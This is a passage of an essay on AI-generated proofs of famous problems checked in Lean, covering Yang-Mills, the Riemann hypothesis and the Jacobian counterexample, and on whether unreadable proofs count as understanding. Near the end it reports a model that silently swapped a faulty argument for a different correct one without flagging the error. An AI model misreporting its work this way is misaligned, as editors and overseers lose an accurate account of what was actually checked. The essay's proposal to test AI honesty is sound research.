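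A developer could make that comparison much easier by linking each lemma in a paper to a Lean theorem with the same statement. Readers would then only need to compare the statements. If the statements matched, every lemma would be true, even if some of the paper's proofs were faulty.

### The withheld Yang-Mills proof

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a partial solution to another of the prize problems, which concerns Yang-Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Mathematicians want a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it can be defined without approximations or contradictions, and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence.

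The company gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists instead of publishing it. They called themselves a shepherding committee and wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. They concentrated on the Lean version, checking whether its definitions were standard and whether it agreed with the informal argument, according to their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

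On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the members as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the long manuscript. They could judge the result without fully understanding the argument because Lean's kernel had checked the steps.

Judging the result still took expert work. The committee had to decide which formal statement would count as the existence of Yang-Mills theory, whereas the Riemann hypothesis already has an agreed definition in Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean mathematics. In a statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak". The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the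 earlier work behind the construction. On the same day, they released everything they still held, including the manuscript, and marked these items as unassessed.

The mathematical physicist Peter Woit rejects the committee's conclusion. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he quotes the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which says that proving a weak kind of existence doesn't count unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. He says OpenAI proved only the weak kind. After the November release, he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessments mostly checked whether the Lean version matched the written claims, and that those covering OpenAI's other physics results were highly incomplete.

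Jaffe was on the committee, and Witten called the proof "a very important milestone", so the people who wrote the rules apparently take a more favourable view. Running Lean again wouldn't settle the argument, because Woit can accept that the formal theorem is true and still deny that it is the theorem the prize asks for.

Humans may be able to understand the proof. It builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, which Witten described as very complicated but without obvious obstacles. He thought ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

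### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some easily described ones. If it is true, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as they could be.

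Alpöge published a four-page statement and a Lean proof, but not an ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 24 years to read it.

The check took about a day. The Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean jointly certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an export of the proof that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

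HeadTopics describes further checks by a researcher named Sutherland. He confirmed that the theorem was the one defined in Mathlib and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes, and another took nearly 28 minutes. A third stopped on five files that exceeded a step limit, then accepted them when he raised the limit.

These checks leave very little room for a mistake in the logic, but they add almost nothing to anyone's understanding, including Alpöge's. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.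 Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

He had also mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later said this figure was a joke. He conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and suggested that much of it might be unnecessary, so 17 million lines may greatly overstate the length of the argument. At the end of November there was still no readable proof. The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize.

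### Whether an unreadable proof is worth having

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, interviewers had been asking mathematicians how they would feel about this outcome, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed in Lean but that nobody could understand. HeadTopics summarises their answers.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, would check the statement, run several independent kernels and compare the results. If they agreed, he would call the proof a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first. He expects researchers to break such a proof into pieces and work through them one at a time.

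Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin-Madison said that a 20-billion-token Lean proof that nobody could read would not, for him, be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He and de Moura disagree about how much is left to do once the computer has accepted a proof, though they may agree that the theorem is true. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers does mathematics to understand, so he would ask the system how it had solved the problem. He values rigorous proof as a check on fallible intuition, but thinks that confirming an understanding is different from having one.

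The strongest argument for accepting unreadable proofs is that people can build on a theorem without knowing why it is true. The number theorist Ken Ono pointed out that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof would turn their conditional results into theorems. An OpenAI result from the autumn has apparently already helped another number theorist, Dongryul Kim. Mosregtoday's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report, describes how his work became simpler after OpenAI announced a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. He didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and nobody had yet verified it. A reliabilist would accept relying on the theorem once its proof had passed a formal check.

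Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London agrees with Thurston in the same report. She says the task of mathematics is to build structures and understand why a result holds. She also called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it depends on structures that people built. If those structures came from people trying to understand things, a field that stopped trying might produce fewer of them, which gives mathematicians a practical reason to care about explanation as well as a personal one. This argument is weaker as a prediction than as an account of the past, because future AI systems might build their own structures.

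Others worry about losing what people learn while they search for a proof. In an online discussion (Chow and Tao, 2025), Chow doubted that a proof's origin matters once someone has vetted it properly. Tao replied that people working in the traditional way produce more than the final text. Physics World reports a related argument by the writer and former mathematician David Bessis, who thinks that verifying AI proofs in Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from them.

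Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguishes between proofs that people don't understand because they are badly explained and proofs so complex that nobody could read them in a lifetime. He thinks a proof that complex would make mathematicians more confident of something they already strongly believed, but would change their working lives very little. If a proof were only badly explained, many people would try to understand it, and AI could help them.

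The Navier-Stokes paper looks like a badly explained proof, since Gómez-Serrano expects it to be useful after rewriting. The Yang-Mills proof is probably the same kind, because human experts had already worked out much of the approach. Nobody can yet tell whether the Riemann proof is too. Its length doesn't settle the question, because a short explanation may exist that no one has found. As with Michie's human window, failing to find one would be only weak evidence that none exists.

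Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that AI systems will become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. If he is right, each result may be understood within a few months of being verified. Otherwise, people will have to do the explaining, and they may get little credit for it, because most of the fame now goes to whoever announces the theorem. Ankur Moitra of MIT expects mathematicians to value different work once solutions are easy to produce, so explanation could gain prestige.

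### How Tao digested the Jacobian counterexample

Mathematicians sometimes call the work of turning a raw proof into an understandable one "digestion". Tao did this quickly and in public with an AI result from July 2026.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take a point with coordinates (x, y, z) to another point, using only addition and multiplication. It said that if such a map always sends nearby points to different places, then it sends all points to different places, so one can always undo it. On 20 July Alpöge posted a formula for a counterexample. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable.

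Anyone can check the failure with a pocket calculator. The formula sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Its third coordinate, for example, is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. This is 0 at the first point, and at the second it is

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

A longer calculation confirms that the map separates nearby points. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the counterexample in Isabelle, another language for formal proofs. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), is dated the day of the announcement.

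The formula still looked like an absurd coincidence. To separate nearby points, the map needs a quantity called its Jacobian determinant to be a non-zero constant. In a general map of the same degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish, and the three polynomials in the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299 for the first number, apparently a slip, and counts only one of the three polynomials.)

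Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog the day after the counterexample was announced. Others had already found a geometric explanation. He rewrote it to use little algebraic geometry and to leave as few coincidences as possible.

The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. There are three ways to write a cubic such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) as such a product, depending on which root goes with the linear factor. The multiplication map therefore sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic, so it has no inverse.

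Near any one pair, though, the product determines the factors. Suppose the linear factor has the root 1, and the roots of the cubic shift slightly to 1.01, 1.98 and 3.02. The root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor. The map therefore separates nearby pairs but not all pairs, as a counterexample must.

The rest of the work is to fit this map into three dimensions. Write the factors as at + b and ct² + dt + e, which have five coefficients. Doubling one factor and halving the other doesn't change the product, so Tao fixes the scale with a condition that also prevents the factors from sharing a root. He then fixes one coefficient of the cubic. The two conditions are

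a²e − abd + cb² = 1

ad + bc = 1

The three-dimensional set left by the equations is ordinary three-dimensional space, as the conjecture requires, although sets defined by equations like these usually aren't. If a is not 0, we can choose a, b and c freely and solve for d and e. If a is 0, the equations become cb² = 1 and bc = 1. Dividing the first by the second gives b = 1, so c = 1, while d and e are free. Every value of a therefore leaves exactly two free numbers, which strongly suggests that the set is ordinary space. Tao finds new coordinates that prove it. When he writes the multiplication map in those coordinates, he gets essentially Alpöge's formula.

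One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. Tao's post meets that standard except for one step. The trick works for only one of the three kinds of condition he could have placed on the cubic, and he wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

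This was an unusually easy case, because the counterexample fits on three lines and is based on a good idea. Tao's next attempt, in August, was on a counterexample to a conjecture about shifting signals in time and frequency, and he titled the post *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*. It is hard to estimate from either post how long it would take to understand 166 pages, let alone 17 million lines of Lean.

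### Testing whether AI can do this work

AI already helps mathematicians digest proofs. Tao disclosed that he had used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian problem and confirm several calculations. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang-Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to produce explanatory documents from it. But Gómez-Serrano could not learn much from the OpenAI manuscript, which was also an AI system's attempt to explain a proof in ordinary mathematical language.

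Nobody seems to have measured whether such documents help. A fair test would start with a verified proof that no one has publicly explained, so that a model can't copy an existing explanation. First Proof's encrypted problems suggest one way to keep proofs out of training data. Researchers would randomly assign mathematicians from the right field to study the raw proof, an AI system's explanation, or a human expert's explanation, all for the same amount of time. The researchers would then take the documents away and set the mathematicians some tasks.

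The most direct task is to rebuild the proof from memory and ordinary reference books, without being told the steps. Small slips wouldn't matter. A reader of Tao's post might forget the exact conditions on a, b, c, d and e, but she could probably recover them if she remembers that a cubic splits in three ways.

Readers should also have to work out what happens when the problem changes, because someone who had memorised an outline could pass the first task and still fail this one. For the Jacobian counterexample, the researchers could ask what happens if the polynomial being split has four roots instead of three. For Navier-Stokes, they could ask which steps use the outside force and whether any of the argument still works without it.

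Researchers should test separately whether the AI system is honest about gaps. They could give it a proof with a broken step and check whether its explanation reports the fault. In Hansen's experiment, the model, when asked to formalize a faulty argument in Lean, returned a different, correct one. That helps someone who only wants the theorem, but an editor who had asked for an explanation of the paper would not learn that the paper's argument was wrong.

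Each test would use up scarce experts, so researchers might begin with graduate students and proofs of moderate importance. They should record how long people take as well as whether they succeed. An AI explanation that takes a month to absorb could be a great improvement on a proof that takes years, even if Tao would have written a better explanation.
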